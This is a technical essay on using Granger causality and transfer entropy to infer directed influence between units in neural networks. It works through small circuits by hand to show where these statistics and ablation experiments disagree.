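# Granger causality as a tool for interpreting neural networks: inferring directed influence from activation time series

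## What Granger causality measures and what an activation trace is

Granger causality is a statistical notion of influence between time series, which are sequences of measurements at successive moments. One series, X, Granger-causes another, Y, if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. The economist Clive Granger (1969) proposed the definition for economic data in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, and neuroscientists later used it to infer which brain regions influence which others. As an artificial neural network processes its input, each of its internal parts also produces a time series of numerical values, which a researcher can save. Running Granger's test on these values shows which parts help predict which others. It is harder to determine how closely these results match the actual influence inside the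 network, because one part can help predict another without influencing it.

### The definition and the test

Granger first defined causality using all the information in the universe up to the previous moment. X causes Y if the best possible prediction of Y from that information has a smaller error variance (the average squared error) than the best possible prediction without the history of X. Granger called the appeal to all available information "completely unreal" and made the definition testable by replacing the universe with a chosen set of recorded series, and the best possible predictors with linear ones, which are weighted sums of past values. He described the result as "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set". A Granger result therefore holds only for a particular set of series, and adding one more series can overturn it.

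In practice the test compares two regressions. The first is an autoregressive model of Y, an equation that predicts Y's current value from its own last $p$ values:

$$Y_t = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i Y_{t-i} + e_t$$

The second adds the last $q$ values of X:

$$Y_t = a'_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j X_{t-j} + e'_t$$

The residuals $e_t$ and $e'_t$ are the part of Y that each equation fails to predict. The lag is the number of steps between a supposed cause and the effect it helps to predict, so $b_3$ is the weight on the value of X three steps earlier.

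Setting every $b_j$ to zero turns the second equation back into the first, so the second can never fit the data worse. Some improvement will therefore appear even when X has nothing to do with Y, and the researcher needs to know whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The usual tool is an F-test, which Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, gives as

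$$F = \frac{(RSS_1 - RSS_2)/(k_2 - k_1)}{RSS_2/(n - k_2)}$$

Here $RSS_1$ and $RSS_2$ are the sums of squared residuals of the first and second equations, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of coefficients in them, and $n$ is the number of data points. A large F is evidence against the hypothesis that all the $b_j$ are zero.

The F-test tells a researcher whether X helps. For how much it helps, the standard measure is the Granger index, the logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances:

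$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(e_t)}{\mathrm{var}(e'_t)}$$

It is zero when X adds nothing and has no upper limit.

An example small enough to do by hand: let X be white noise, a series of independent random values, with variance 1. Let Y follow X one step later at half strength, with some noise of its own:

$$Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \text{noise of variance } 0.25$$

The variance of Y is then $0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Y's own past does not help predict it, because every value of Y comes from a new value of X and new noise. The first regression therefore leaves a residual variance of 0.5. The second has a coefficient of 0.5 on the last value of X and leaves only the noise, with variance 0.25. The Granger index from X to Y is $\ln(0.5/0.25) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The index from Y to X is zero, because Y's past depends only on noise and old values of X, which do not help predict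 the next value of X. With 200 data points and one lag of each series, the residual sums of squares are about 100 and 50, so F is about 197, well above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

The index of 0.69 depends on how X varies over time as well as on how strongly X acts on Y. Suppose X changes gradually, so that each value is 0.9 times the last one plus a fresh random part, with the overall variance still 1. The equation for Y is the same as before. But Y's last value now carries some information about X's value, so the first regression (still with one lag) predicts Y better and leaves a variance of about 0.40. The index drops to 0.47, although X acts on Y just as strongly as it did.

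*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) derives the general rule for a linear system of two variables in which influence runs one way. It defines the response as the squared coefficient times the variance of the source, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. Leaving the source out then raises the prediction error by a proportion equal to that response multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between source and receiver. In the drifting example $\rho^2$ is about 0.4, which accounts for the whole drop. In brain scans of ten people, divided into 80 regions, the Granger measure was 39 per cent below the response when the regression included only the receiving region's past, and 73 per cent below when it included every other region too. The response in that comparison was estimated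 from a fitted linear model, not measured by stimulating the brains. A Granger index therefore measures what X alone contributes to the prediction, and a low index between two strongly correlated series is poor evidence that the connection is weak.

### Transfer entropy

Linear regression also has a blind spot. If Y depended on the square of X's last value, and X were symmetric around zero, the regression would find no relation at all. Transfer entropy avoids this by counting information instead of squared error. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it in 2000 as

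$$T_{X \to Y} = \sum p\big(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big) \log \frac{p\big(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}\big)}$$

where $y_t^{(k)}$ stands for the last $k$ values of Y and $x_t^{(l)}$ for the last $l$ values of X. The fraction compares two probabilities for Y's next value, one that takes X's past into account and one that leaves it out. If X's past makes no difference the fraction is 1 everywhere, its logarithm is 0, and so is the transfer entropy. Written with entropies, where $H$ measures uncertainty, the same quantity is

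$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y\text{'s past}) - H(Y_t \mid Y\text{'s past},\, X\text{'s past})$$

so it is the information X's past gives about Y's next value once Y's own past is known.

Schreiber's test of transfer entropy shows why the last condition matters. He used a chain of simple chaotic equations in which each link acts only on the next. At one coupling strength, the whole chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Mutual information, an older, symmetric measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, was one bit between neighbours because they shared this pattern, although no information was passing between them by then. Transfer entropy was zero there, and against the direction of the coupling it was consistent with zero at every strength he tried.

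For one important class of data the two approaches coincide. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that when all the series are jointly Gaussian (every collection of their values follows a multivariate normal distribution), the Granger index is exactly twice the transfer entropy. The proof is short. A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e v)$. Transfer entropy is a difference between two such entropies, one for each regression's residual variance, and in the subtraction everything cancels except half the logarithm of the ratio:

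$$T_{X \to Y} = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(e_t)}{\mathrm{var}(e'_t)} = \tfrac12\, G_{X \to Y}$$

If the noise in the first worked example is Gaussian, the transfer entropy is therefore 0.35 in natural units, which is half a bit.

The choice between the two measures therefore depends mostly on the data. For Gaussian series, nonlinear refinements add nothing to the linear test, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) points out. For other data, transfer entropy can pick up dependence that the regression misses, but the researcher has to estimate whole probability distributions from a finite recording. Barnett and colleagues warn that the simplest method, sorting the values into bins, often fails to converge on the right answer. They also warn that significance testing is likely to be hard, because they knew of no general result for how the estimates vary by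 chance.

### Other series in the picture

When applied to two series at a time, both measures can indicate direct influence where there is none. If a third variable, called a common driver, influences X after one step and Y after two, X will predict Y without acting on it. Granger described the "spurious causality" that results from leaving out such a variable. A two-series test also cannot distinguish a direct link from a chain in which X acts on Z and Z acts on Y, because X predicts Y in both cases.

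The remedy is the conditional test, which puts the past of the other recorded series, Z, into both regressions. The index keeps its form:

$$G_{X \to Y \mid Z} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(Y_t \text{ given the past of } Y \text{ and } Z)}{\mathrm{var}(Y_t \text{ given the past of } Y, Z \text{ and } X)}$$

Each variance here is the variance of the residuals. Transfer entropy has a conditional version defined in the same way, and for Gaussian data the two conditional measures still differ by a factor of two. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows the effect of conditioning by deriving both pairwise and conditional transfer entropy exactly for tree-shaped networks of Gaussian variables, where the true links are known. Pairwise transfer entropy was positive for many pairs with no direct link, while the properly conditioned measure was positive only for directly linked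 pairs.

Conditioning on each additional series adds coefficients to estimate from the same recording. Schreiber, who proposed conditioning on a known driver, expected "immense numerical problems" with many drivers. Adedayo adds that conditioning on a shared effect of two variables can create a false link between them, and therefore accepts a link only if it passes both a two-series check and the conditional one. Conditioning is also limited to recorded series, so any interaction these methods find is relative to the set of observed nodes, as Amblard and Michel (2009) stress in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*.

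### What there is to record in a network

A neural network calculates its output from an input using weights, which are fixed once training ends. The intermediate results of this calculation are called activations, and they change with every input. Most networks arrange the calculation in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's results as its input.

Nearly all recent language models are transformers, a design from 2017. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) outlines, a transformer converts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, which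 is the only way it can affect later layers. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

Each layer consists of a set of attention heads, often dozens in parallel, and a feed-forward block. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and it calculates separately which positions to draw on and what to carry over from them. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons, each with a single number as its activation. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a much larger set of learned features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the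 parts of a model that matter, reports that the number of features is typically 16 to 128 times the width of the vector they come from. Training penalises activity so that few features are active on any one input. The feature values are therefore far from Gaussian, which is a reason to prefer transfer entropy to the linear index.

In a Granger test, a unit is any part of a network whose activity the researcher records: a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a learned feature. Its activation trace is the sequence of values it takes along a chosen time axis. For a neuron or a feature, each value is a single number. An attention head outputs a vector at every step, so the researcher must either reduce it to one number, such as its length, or use a version of the index that accepts vectors. Barnett and colleagues handle vectors by replacing the residual variance with the determinant of the residuals'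 covariance matrix. Reducing the vector to one number is simpler but loses information. For example, a trace of the vector's length stays flat when only its direction changes.

Stock prices and brain signals are recorded over time, but a neural network's activations have no built-in time scale, so the researcher must decide what counts as a step. In a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, a step is one update of that state. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists influence between recurrent units among the existing uses of transfer entropy. In any network with layers, a step can be one layer, so that the trace follows a single input from layer to layer. In a language model, a step can also be one token position, so that the trace follows one unit along the text. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional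 Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have seldom analysed this kind of series systematically. The choice of step affects what a result can mean, because the architecture already rules out influence between some activations.

### Why watch a system that anyone can change

People who study neural networks can read every weight and change any activation, whereas economists cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate. Changing a unit's value from outside and observing what follows is called an intervention. The two standard kinds are ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and activation patching, which replaces the unit's value with its value from another run.

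Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known patching experiment by Kevin Meng and others. A model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then repeat the noisy run many times, restoring one internal state from the clean run each time, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. The states that recover the probability are mostly in early feed-forward blocks at the words "Space Needle" and in late attention layers at the end of the sentence.

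Patching provides causal evidence that no recording can. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge in their first paragraph that only perturbing a system identifies its physical causes unambiguously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is too strong for a single patch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a patch can mislead because the restored value may not fit the rest of the altered run, or because redundant circuits may do the same job, so that changing one of them shows little. It recommends looking for a pattern across several kinds of intervention. Interventions are still better causal evidence than recordings, so the case for using Granger's test on networks has to rest on something other than the strength of its causal evidence.

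Part of that case is the number of model runs that patching requires. Patching $k$ components on $n$ inputs takes on the order of $nk$ runs, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so patching each of them on a thousand prompts takes about a million runs. Redundant heads must be patched jointly, and there are more than half a million pairs to try on each prompt. For neurons at particular token positions, *AtP* (2024) describes billions of candidates. Recording, by contrast, takes one run per prompt and yields the traces of all the units at once.

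The argument that Granger tests save computation is weaker than it looks, though, because attribution patching also takes little computation and does use the weights. It estimates the effect of every possible patch from gradients, the rates at which the output would change with each activation, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that these estimates can be far from the true effects. It also shows that a modest number of exact patches can correct many of the remaining estimates, cutting the error on single prompts by up to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. One advantage of a Granger test is that it compares units with each other and needs no chosen output, whereas attribution patching,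 as people normally use it, scores each component by its effect on a chosen output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another.

A better reason, I would have said, lies in the difference between a connection that exists and a connection that a network uses.

Neuroscientists have long distinguished anatomical connectivity, the physical wiring, from functional and effective connectivity, which concern activity. Amblard and Michel describe functional connectivity as dependence between signals and effective connectivity as dependence with a direction. A network's weights correspond to the anatomy. In a transformer, any layer can in principle affect any later one through the residual stream, so almost all components are connected. Yet Elhage and colleagues observe that an attention head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of as many as tens of thousands,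 and that two heads can easily write to separate parts and never interact. The earlier positions a head draws on also depend on the text. The weights alone therefore do not show how much information passes between two heads on a given kind of input, whereas activation traces are recorded while the network processes that input.

The most modest reason to use a Granger test is to screen units for intervention. Researchers already rank units by crude measures, such as the size of their activations, before intervening on them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call this a first pass, and note that a large activation may have no effect if a later layer cancels it. A Granger test could be used the same way, and would add information about direction and delay. Screening requires less proof, because a false link leads to only one wasted intervention. A missed link is worse, because nobody will go back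 to check it. Such misses are likely, since the index shrinks between correlated units.

Interpreting a Granger result as influence, even provisionally, requires several assumptions that the regressions do not check. The recordings must include every common driver, and in a language model the input text is a common driver of every unit. The lags in the regression must cover the delay of the influence. The time steps must also be short enough, because slow sampling can make a one-way influence look mutual or instantaneous, as Granger pointed out. Finally, the statistics of the traces must stay stable over the recording, so that one set of coefficients fits all of it.

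Granger's theory also requires a series to have some randomness, because if its own past predicts it perfectly, another series cannot improve the prediction. This condition matters more for networks than for economies, because a trained network usually computes its activations deterministically from its input. The unpredictability in its traces must then come from variation in the inputs, random sampling of next tokens, or noise that the experimenter adds.

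## Small circuits worked by hand

Nobody knows in advance which Granger results are right in a trained network. In a circuit of two to four units with simple equations, we can calculate both the exact Granger index and the effect of an ablation, and see whether they agree. In each of five such circuits, they disagree for a different reason. Y is always the receiving unit, and every noise term is independent of everything else. The variances and probabilities are exact, as they would be in an infinitely long recording, so none of the errors come from a shortage of data.

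### A common driver

Let Z be white noise with variance 1 that acts on X after one step and on Y after two:

$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + \text{noise of variance } 0.25, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + \text{noise of variance } 0.25$$

No connection runs between X and Y. Y's own past contains only older values of Z, which do not help predict $Z_{t-2}$, so the regression without X leaves Y's full variance of 1.25. The last value of X, however, is $Z_{t-2}$ plus noise, a blurred copy of what Y is about to receive. The covariance between $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ is 1 and the variance of X is 1.25, so the regression with X leaves

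$$1.25 - \frac{1^2}{1.25} = 0.45$$

The Granger index from X to Y is $\ln(1.25/0.45)$, or 1.02, which is higher than the 0.69 in the earlier example, where X did act on Y. The index from Y to X is zero, so the false link appears to run only from X to Y. Ablating X would not change Y, because X does not appear in Y's equation.

Conditioning on Z gives the right answer if the regressions reach back far enough and the recording of Z is accurate. With $Z_{t-2}$ in both regressions, each leaves only the noise, whose variance is 0.25, and the index is 0. With a single lag, the regressions contain only $Z_{t-1}$, which is unrelated to $Y_t$, and the index stays at 1.02. If the recording of Z has noise of variance 0.25, the index drops only to 0.22.

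Neuroscientists can encounter this circuit when they record from two neurons at once. *When Two Become One* (Chicharro and Ledberg, 2012) describes a neuron whose voltage tends to rise just after another neuron fires. The firing neuron may be exciting the other, or both may be receiving the same input. An experimenter can find out which by injecting current into the firing neuron to make it fire regardless of its inputs.

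Often nobody has recorded the driver. In *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks*, Stramaglia, Cortes and Marinazzo (2014) consider a hidden signal that drives many X units after one step and a target after two. The pairwise index from any X to the target stays the same however many X units there are, while the index conditioned on all the other X units shrinks towards zero. With the noise levels used above, the conditional index is 1.02 for one unit, 0.22 for two and 0.01 for ten. Stramaglia and colleagues count this as a failure of conditioning, because every X carries information about the target. For predicting the effect of ablation, however, 0.01 is nearly right, since no X acts on the target. The conditional index gets this close only because the average of the other X units approximates the hidden signal well.

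### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a logical operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Let X and W be independent coin flips, each with a new value of 0 or 1 at every step, and let

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus W_{t-1}$$

where $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or. Suppose X's last value was 1. Then Y will be 1 if W was 0, and 0 if W was 1, with equal probability. X's past alone gives no information about Y, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0, and so is the transfer entropy from W. For someone who already knows W, though, X settles the value of Y completely, and the conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit. By the same reasoning it is 1 bit for W given X, although Y contains only one bit in total.

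The linear Granger index is 0 even with conditioning. Y has no covariance with either input, and the inputs have none with each other, so a regression on both gives each a coefficient of 0. Stramaglia and colleagues studied a similar circuit with continuous values, in which the target receives one noise signal directly and also the product of that signal with a second. A pairwise test missed the second signal, which acts only through the product, and a conditional test found it only when the regression included products of the inputs.

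Ablating X sets it to 0 and turns Y into a copy of W. This changes Y on half of the steps, the ones where X would have been 1. Comparing Y step by step reveals the change, but comparing only averages does not, because Y is still 1 half of the time. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka, 2024) makes the same point in Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about interventions, where X has no total effect on the distribution of Y but has a direct effect once W is held constant. Ablation can therefore miss an exclusive-or too, if the score compares averages over many inputs.

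This circuit is one of two in a well-known critique of transfer entropy by James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2016. In the other circuit, Y's own last value takes the place of W:

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

The transfer entropy from X to Y is now 1 bit per step, because transfer entropy always takes Y's own past into account. X's past alone gives no information about Y here either, so whether the bit seems to come from X or from Y's past depends on which is considered first. James and colleagues argue that the bit belongs to the two together and can't be assigned to either. In their view, transfer entropy overestimates the flow of information in this circuit and underestimates influence in the three-unit one.

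They trace both errors to a common misreading of conditioning as subtraction. The information that X gives about Y once W is known is not what remains of X's information after W's share has gone, and it can be larger than what X gives alone. A scheme called partial information decomposition shows why. It divides what X and W together reveal about Y into redundancy $R$, which each of them carries alone, a unique part for each ($U_X$ and $U_W$), and synergy $S$, which only the pair provides. Then

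$$I(X;Y) = R + U_X, \qquad I(X;Y \mid W) = U_X + S$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Conditioning removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. An exclusive-or of fair coin flips is all synergy, which is why the score jumps from 0 to 1 bit.

James and colleagues suggest that only the unique part should be called a flow, but acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure it. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses intrinsic transfer entropy, a later measure by James and two others that leaves out synergy. It equals ordinary transfer entropy only where synergy contributes nothing.

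For a researcher looking for influence inside a network, the most important part of this critique is the pairwise zero in the three-unit circuit, because screening connections by pairwise scores would discard two real ones. The objection to the score of 1 bit matters much less. Whether a bit that depends on two units "flows" from one of them is largely a question of definition, and since ablating X does change Y in both circuits, the score would lead the researcher to a real connection.

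That zero also depends on the coin flips being fair. Kořenek and colleagues calculated what happens to the same operation when they are not (all scores in bits):

| Chance that X is 1 | Chance that W is 1 | X alone | W alone | X, given W | W, given X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

If W is usually 1, Y is usually the opposite of X, so X becomes a useful predictor of Y. W itself does not help predict Y until X is also biased toward 0 or 1. The wiring is the same in all three rows.

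Exclusive-or is also an extreme case among logical operations. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) gives the pairwise scores for all 16 operations on two fair bits. Exclusive-or and its negation are the only operations that depend on both inputs but score 0 for each. Eight others, such as AND and OR, score 0.31 bits for each input, a total of 0.62 against an output entropy of 0.81. A pairwise test would therefore detect both inputs of an AND gate but understate their combined influence. The remaining six depend on one input or none, and their scores are correct. These calculations don't show how often working networks rely on exclusive-or, which would have to be measured.

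### Two copies of one signal

Now let X be white noise with variance 1, let C be an exact copy of X, and connect only X to Y:

$$Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \text{noise of variance } 0.25$$

In pairwise tests against Y, X and C each have an index of 0.69. In conditional tests, each has an index of 0, because neither copy adds information once the other is in the regression. The regression on both copies also has no unique solution, since any two coefficients that add up to 0.5 fit equally well. Ablation does distinguish them. Setting X to zero halves Y's variance from 0.5 to 0.25, while setting C to zero leaves it unchanged.

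A better statistic would not help here, because swapping the labels X and C leaves the recording unchanged. In terms of the decomposition, X and C are entirely redundant. We should expect near-copies in a transformer, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs forward to later layers.

If the copy is slightly imperfect, the conditional test can in principle identify the right unit. With noise of variance 0.01 added to C, the conditional index is 0.01 for X and 0 for C. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an index of 0.01 at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires roughly 800 time steps, compared with about a dozen for an index of 0.69. *Redundant variables and Granger causality* (2009) likewise reports that recognising two variables as redundant takes a large amount of data.

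One remedy is to test redundant units as a group. Stramaglia, Angelini and colleagues (2015), in *Synergetic and redundant information flow detected by unnormalized Granger causality*, look for the grouping that maximises the total increase in prediction error when each group is left out in turn. In their example, a hidden signal drives two noisy copies of itself and, one step later, a target. The increases from leaving out each copy separately sum to only 0.18, because the remaining copy supplies much of the same information. Leaving out both together gives an increase of 0.88. Grouping therefore recovers how much the copies predict, but it doesn't show how the units are connected. Neither copy acts on the target in this example, so ablating both would not affect it.

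Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, define a measure of causal strength that does give the right answer for copies. To measure the strength of the connection from X to Y, they cut it and give Y random values drawn independently from X's distribution instead. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the system's distributions before and after the cut. In the circuit above, it is 0.35 in natural units for X and 0 for C.

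Janzing and colleagues also prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds this strength, and that the two are equal when Y's inputs are independent of each other. Calculating the strength requires knowing how Y would respond if X and C differed, which they never do in the recording. Economists would have to assume the answer, but a researcher studying a neural network can find it with an activation patch, by replacing X's value only on its connection to Y with its value from a randomly chosen run.

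### A signal that repeats

Let X alternate forever between 0 and 1, and let Y copy it one step later, so that $Y_t = X_{t-1}$. Y then alternates too, and its last value determines its next one. X's past therefore adds no information, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0. The Granger index is undefined, because the regressions with and without X's past both predict perfectly and the ratio of their errors is 0/0. Yet X controls Y entirely, so if an experimenter holds X at 0, Y stops alternating one step later.

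Transfer entropy detects the connection once X is slightly irregular. Suppose X has a 1 per cent chance at each step of repeating its last value instead of switching. The transfer entropy is then 0.08 bits, which is the uncertainty about whether X has just repeated itself. It rises to 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and to 1 bit at 50 per cent, where X is a coin flip. Y copies X perfectly in all three cases, so the transfer entropy depends only on how unpredictable X is.

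Schreiber's repeating chain is another such case. He found zero information transfer between its links, which was correct for what he was measuring, but the equations still coupled the links, and disturbing one would still have affected the next.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same split in a cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update by a fixed rule from their own last state and their two neighbours'. Under the rule used, most of the row settles into a background that repeats every four steps, with irregular patterns moving across it. A cell could not produce a four-step cycle alone, so the background depends on constant influence between neighbours. Transfer entropy in the background was close to zero, but a measure based on intervention was as high there as in the moving patterns. Averaged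 over the automaton, transfer entropy from the left-hand neighbour was 0.08 bits (0.19 with conditioning), and the interventional measure was 0.52.

Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct answers to different questions. They recommend intervening first to find which units are causes, then using transfer entropy to describe what those causes contribute. Using a Granger test to choose units for ablation reverses this order, and will miss connections that keep a regular rhythm going.

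Two units can also copy each other. Janzing and colleagues recount an example in which X and Y each take the other's last value. Each unit's past then predicts its own future, so the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, although altering either unit would change the other. Barrett and Barnett (2013) defend such zeros in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*. They argue that a variable fully determined by another's past has no independent influence on that other variable, so zero is the proper score. Chicharro and Ledberg conclude that when two units act on each other, it usually makes no sense to ask how much of one unit's natural activity the other causes. They argue that the question has an answer only when the source runs independently of the receiver. Ablating a unit in a loop still gives a result, but it describes how the network behaves once the loop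 is broken.

### Noise that shrinks to nothing

The last circuit has a single connection of fixed weight, $Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, where X is white noise with variance 1. If the noise in Y has variance $\sigma^2$, the index is

$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{0.25 + \sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{0.25}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The Granger causality from X to Y is 0.69 for $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, 3.26 for $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and 7.82 for $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears. Ablating X lowers Y's variance by 0.25 in every case. Conversely, different weights can give the same value. A weight of 2 with noise of variance 4 also gives 0.69, although the connection is four times as strong.

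An ordinary forward pass, a network's calculation of its output from its input, has no noise, so a regression that includes everything that feeds into Y should leave no error. Suppose $Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + 0.5\,W_{t-1}$ exactly, where W is another white noise signal with variance 1. If the researcher doesn't record W, it acts as noise and the index from X is 0.69. If the researcher records W and conditions on it, the index for the same circuit is $\ln(0.25/0)$, which is infinite. In a real network, the "noise" in a Granger index consists of the units that the researcher did not record and whatever part of a nonlinear calculation the regression cannot fit.

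Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that the transfer entropy from one unit to another is infinite when the second unit's next value is an exact function of both units' last values and its own last value alone leaves a continuous range of next values possible. If the first unit makes no difference, the transfer entropy is zero. They compare two rules for combining numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, one that keeps the fractional part of $u + v$ and one that keeps the fractional part of $100(u + v)$. Transfer entropy is infinite under both rules, even though knowing $u$ and $v$ to two decimal places narrows the first result to a range of 0.02 and reveals nothing about the second.

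Adding noise makes the number finite but may not make it informative. For rules that multiply a number by $d$ and keep the fractional part, Bian and Bollt show that uniform noise of size $\varepsilon$ gives $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ whatever $d$ is, so the result depends only on the noise size the experimenter chose. In linear circuits with the same noise added to every receiving unit, by contrast, the formula above still increases with the weight, so it can rank connections even though the size of each score depends on the noise.

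Bian and Bollt prefer to sort the values into bins. With bins of width $\Delta$ and an evenly distributed input, the score is $\ln(1/\Delta) - \ln d$. For 300 bins that is 5.01 when $d$ is 2 and 3.40 when $d$ is 10, so the rule that scrambles more gets the lower score, as it should. With 3,000 bins both scores would be 2.30 higher, so scores are comparable only if they use the same bins.

Barrett and Barnett do not dispute that the index is a poor guide to weights. They reply to critics who made this complaint that the index measures how much prediction improves, not the coefficients of the mechanism. They count it as a virtue that rescaling does not affect the index. If X becomes ten times larger and its coefficient ten times smaller, the index stays the same. This is a fair point for neural networks, because in many of them one can double a neuron's output and halve its outgoing weights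 without changing what the network does, so a raw weight is not a good measure of influence either.

The index also ignores what the receiving unit does with its input. Let Y keep a fraction $a$ of its own last value:

$$Y_t = a\,Y_{t-1} + 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \text{noise of variance } 0.25$$

Both regressions contain $Y_{t-1}$, so both can account for the $aY_{t-1}$ term, and the index is 0.69 for any $a$. But with $a = 0.95$, the effect of a single push from X takes more than 13 steps to fall by half, and ablating X lowers Y's variance by 2.56 instead of 0.25.

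Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, consider this a serious fault because neuroscientists usually want to explain the activity of the receiving region. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, reply that the index is an effect size for directed information flow, not a description of mechanism. Stokes and Purdon answer that investigators will interpret it as mechanism anyway. The two sides agree on the mathematics. Like Stokes and Purdon, interpretability researchers usually want to know what makes a unit behave as it does, which the index does not explain.

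Chicharro and Ledberg separate three questions that people often conflate: whether a connection exists, how it works, and how large its effect is. An infinite transfer entropy is enough to establish that a connection exists, but it can't be used to compare the sizes of effects.

### What better tests cost

Conditional and multivariate tests, the standard reply to these examples, fix only some of the failures. They remove the false link created by the common driver, if the driver was recorded, and they detect both inputs of the exclusive-or. Conditioning makes the results worse for the two copies, and it cannot help with the alternating signal, because Y's own past already predicts Y completely.

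Adedayo's rule, which accepts a link only if it passes both a pairwise and a conditional test, does not solve this problem, although he argues that the links it accepts are the true ones. In the exclusive-or circuit, both real links fail the pairwise test, and in the circuit with two copies, the one real link fails the conditional test, so the rule rejects all three. When a common driver is unrecorded, the false link from X to Y passes both tests, so the rule accepts it.

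Kořenek and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a unit counts as a cause only if it gives information about the target no matter which other units one conditions on, if any. Neither input of the exclusive-or qualifies, but the pair does, so they draw a single "hyperlink" from the pair to Y. The hyperlink answers a complaint by James and colleagues that graphs with arrows between single units cannot represent such a relationship. The definition is slightly awkward for planning ablations, because neither input counts as a cause even though ablating either one alone changes Y.

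Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation. With 30 candidate sources, each one has $2^{29}$ possible conditioning sets, more than 500 million. Practical algorithms avoid this by adding predictors one at a time, but Kořenek and colleagues warn that these algorithms may stop before they find an exclusive-or relationship, because neither input looks useful by itself.

Even a single fully conditional test needs a great deal of data. Estimating the transfer entropy between two binary units, conditioned on 10 others with one lag each, requires estimating the probabilities of $2^{13}$, or 8,192, combinations of values. With 20 others, there are more than eight million combinations. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami raise the same objection to measures that separate out synergy, because their requirements may grow exponentially.

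Conditioning on a few well-chosen units is a less demanding compromise. Stramaglia and colleagues tried this on a chain of ten chaotic units with nine true links. Full conditioning found exactly those nine, while pairwise tests added indirect ones. Conditioning on a single extra unit also found the right nine when that unit had the strongest pairwise influence on the target. Choosing the unit that carried the most information about the supposed cause did not work.

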